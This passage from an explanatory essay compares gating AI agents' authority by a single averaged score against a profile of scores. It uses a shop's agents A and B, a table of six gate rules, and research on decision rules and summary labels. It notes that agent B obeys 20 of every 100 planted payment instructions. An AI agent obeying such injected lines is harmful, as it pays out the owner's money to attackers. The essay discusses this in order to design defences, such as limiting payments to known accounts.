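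Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, argue that uncertainty should not affect a yes-or-no decision. They point out that if overlapping ranges count as ties, a chain of overlaps can make the best candidate tie with the worst, so they would choose the highest scorer. That is sensible for a single choice between two candidates. But a gate can also require more tests, and a wide range shows when they would be worthwhile, especially if the agent will make thousands of payments.

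### Six gates for agents A and B

The table compares the average with the five alternatives. For the folder, the shop ignores the mark for resisting planted instructions, because only staff can add files.

| What the gate uses | The shop's rule | Shared folder | $240 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | At least 75 | Both read it | Both pay |
| Every dimension | At least 75 on each relevant one | Both read it | Only B pays |
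| User's priorities | Choose the agent that wins most draws | A reads it | B pays |
| Limits on the action | Read-only access; known accounts only; owner confirms payments above $100 | Both read it | Both need confirmation |
| A person's decision | Manager sees all four marks and grants authority | Probably both | Probably B, under supervision |
| Average and lowest mark | At least 75; staff review if the lowest relevant mark is below 60 | Both read it | B pays; A's payment goes to staff |

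Under most of these gates, the shop would choose agent B for the invoice, but agent B still obeys 20 of every 100 hidden payment lines. Only limiting payments to known accounts reliably stops those payments, so the shop has good reason to use that limit alongside any other gate.

### Where a single number does better

Experiments with people give some support for using a single number. In *Improving Patients’ Choice of Clinician by Including Roll-up Measures*, Cerully, Parker and colleagues had 550 people choose a clinician from a website that showed detailed scores, summary scores or both. Of those who saw only the details, 36.3% chose a clinician whom others outperformed, compared with 23.4% of those who saw only summaries and 25.6% of those who saw both. People who saw only details also chose against their own stated priorities more often, but the gap was smaller, at 51.2% compared with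 45.6% for summaries alone.

That smaller gap is more relevant to agents A and B, because neither outperforms the other on everything. The experiment still suggests that someone choosing between agents should see a summary along with the profile.

Research on food labels offers similar evidence. *Nutri-Score and NutrInform Battery* tested two labels on 1,064 Italians, and those who saw a single summary grade were more inclined to buy healthier products than those who saw separate figures for each nutrient. A 2026 review, *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, describes the effects on actual purchases as modest.

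These results matter mainly where people make the decision, since an automated gate can process four numbers as reliably as one. Meijer and colleagues cite strong evidence that combining information by a fixed rule predicts at least as well as combining it by judgement, and usually better when people would otherwise weigh the same facts differently from case to case. They also warn that people who override a rule tend to make its results worse, which is a concern for Sato's design. However, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found that rules and clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 of 46 comparisons. Requiring an agent to pass every dimension is also a fixed rule, so evidence for rules over intuition is not evidence for averaging the scores instead of keeping a profile.

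The practical case for a single score is stronger, because it needs fewer cutoffs, and fewer cutoffs are easier to audit. If an auditor tests forty cutoffs against past results and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect about two to look wrong by chance.

A profile also takes more data. The shop can estimate agent B's average to within about 4 points from 400 tests, 100 on each dimension. Estimating all four marks that precisely would take 1,600 tests. If the shop can run only 400, it has to choose between one fairly precise number and four rough ones.
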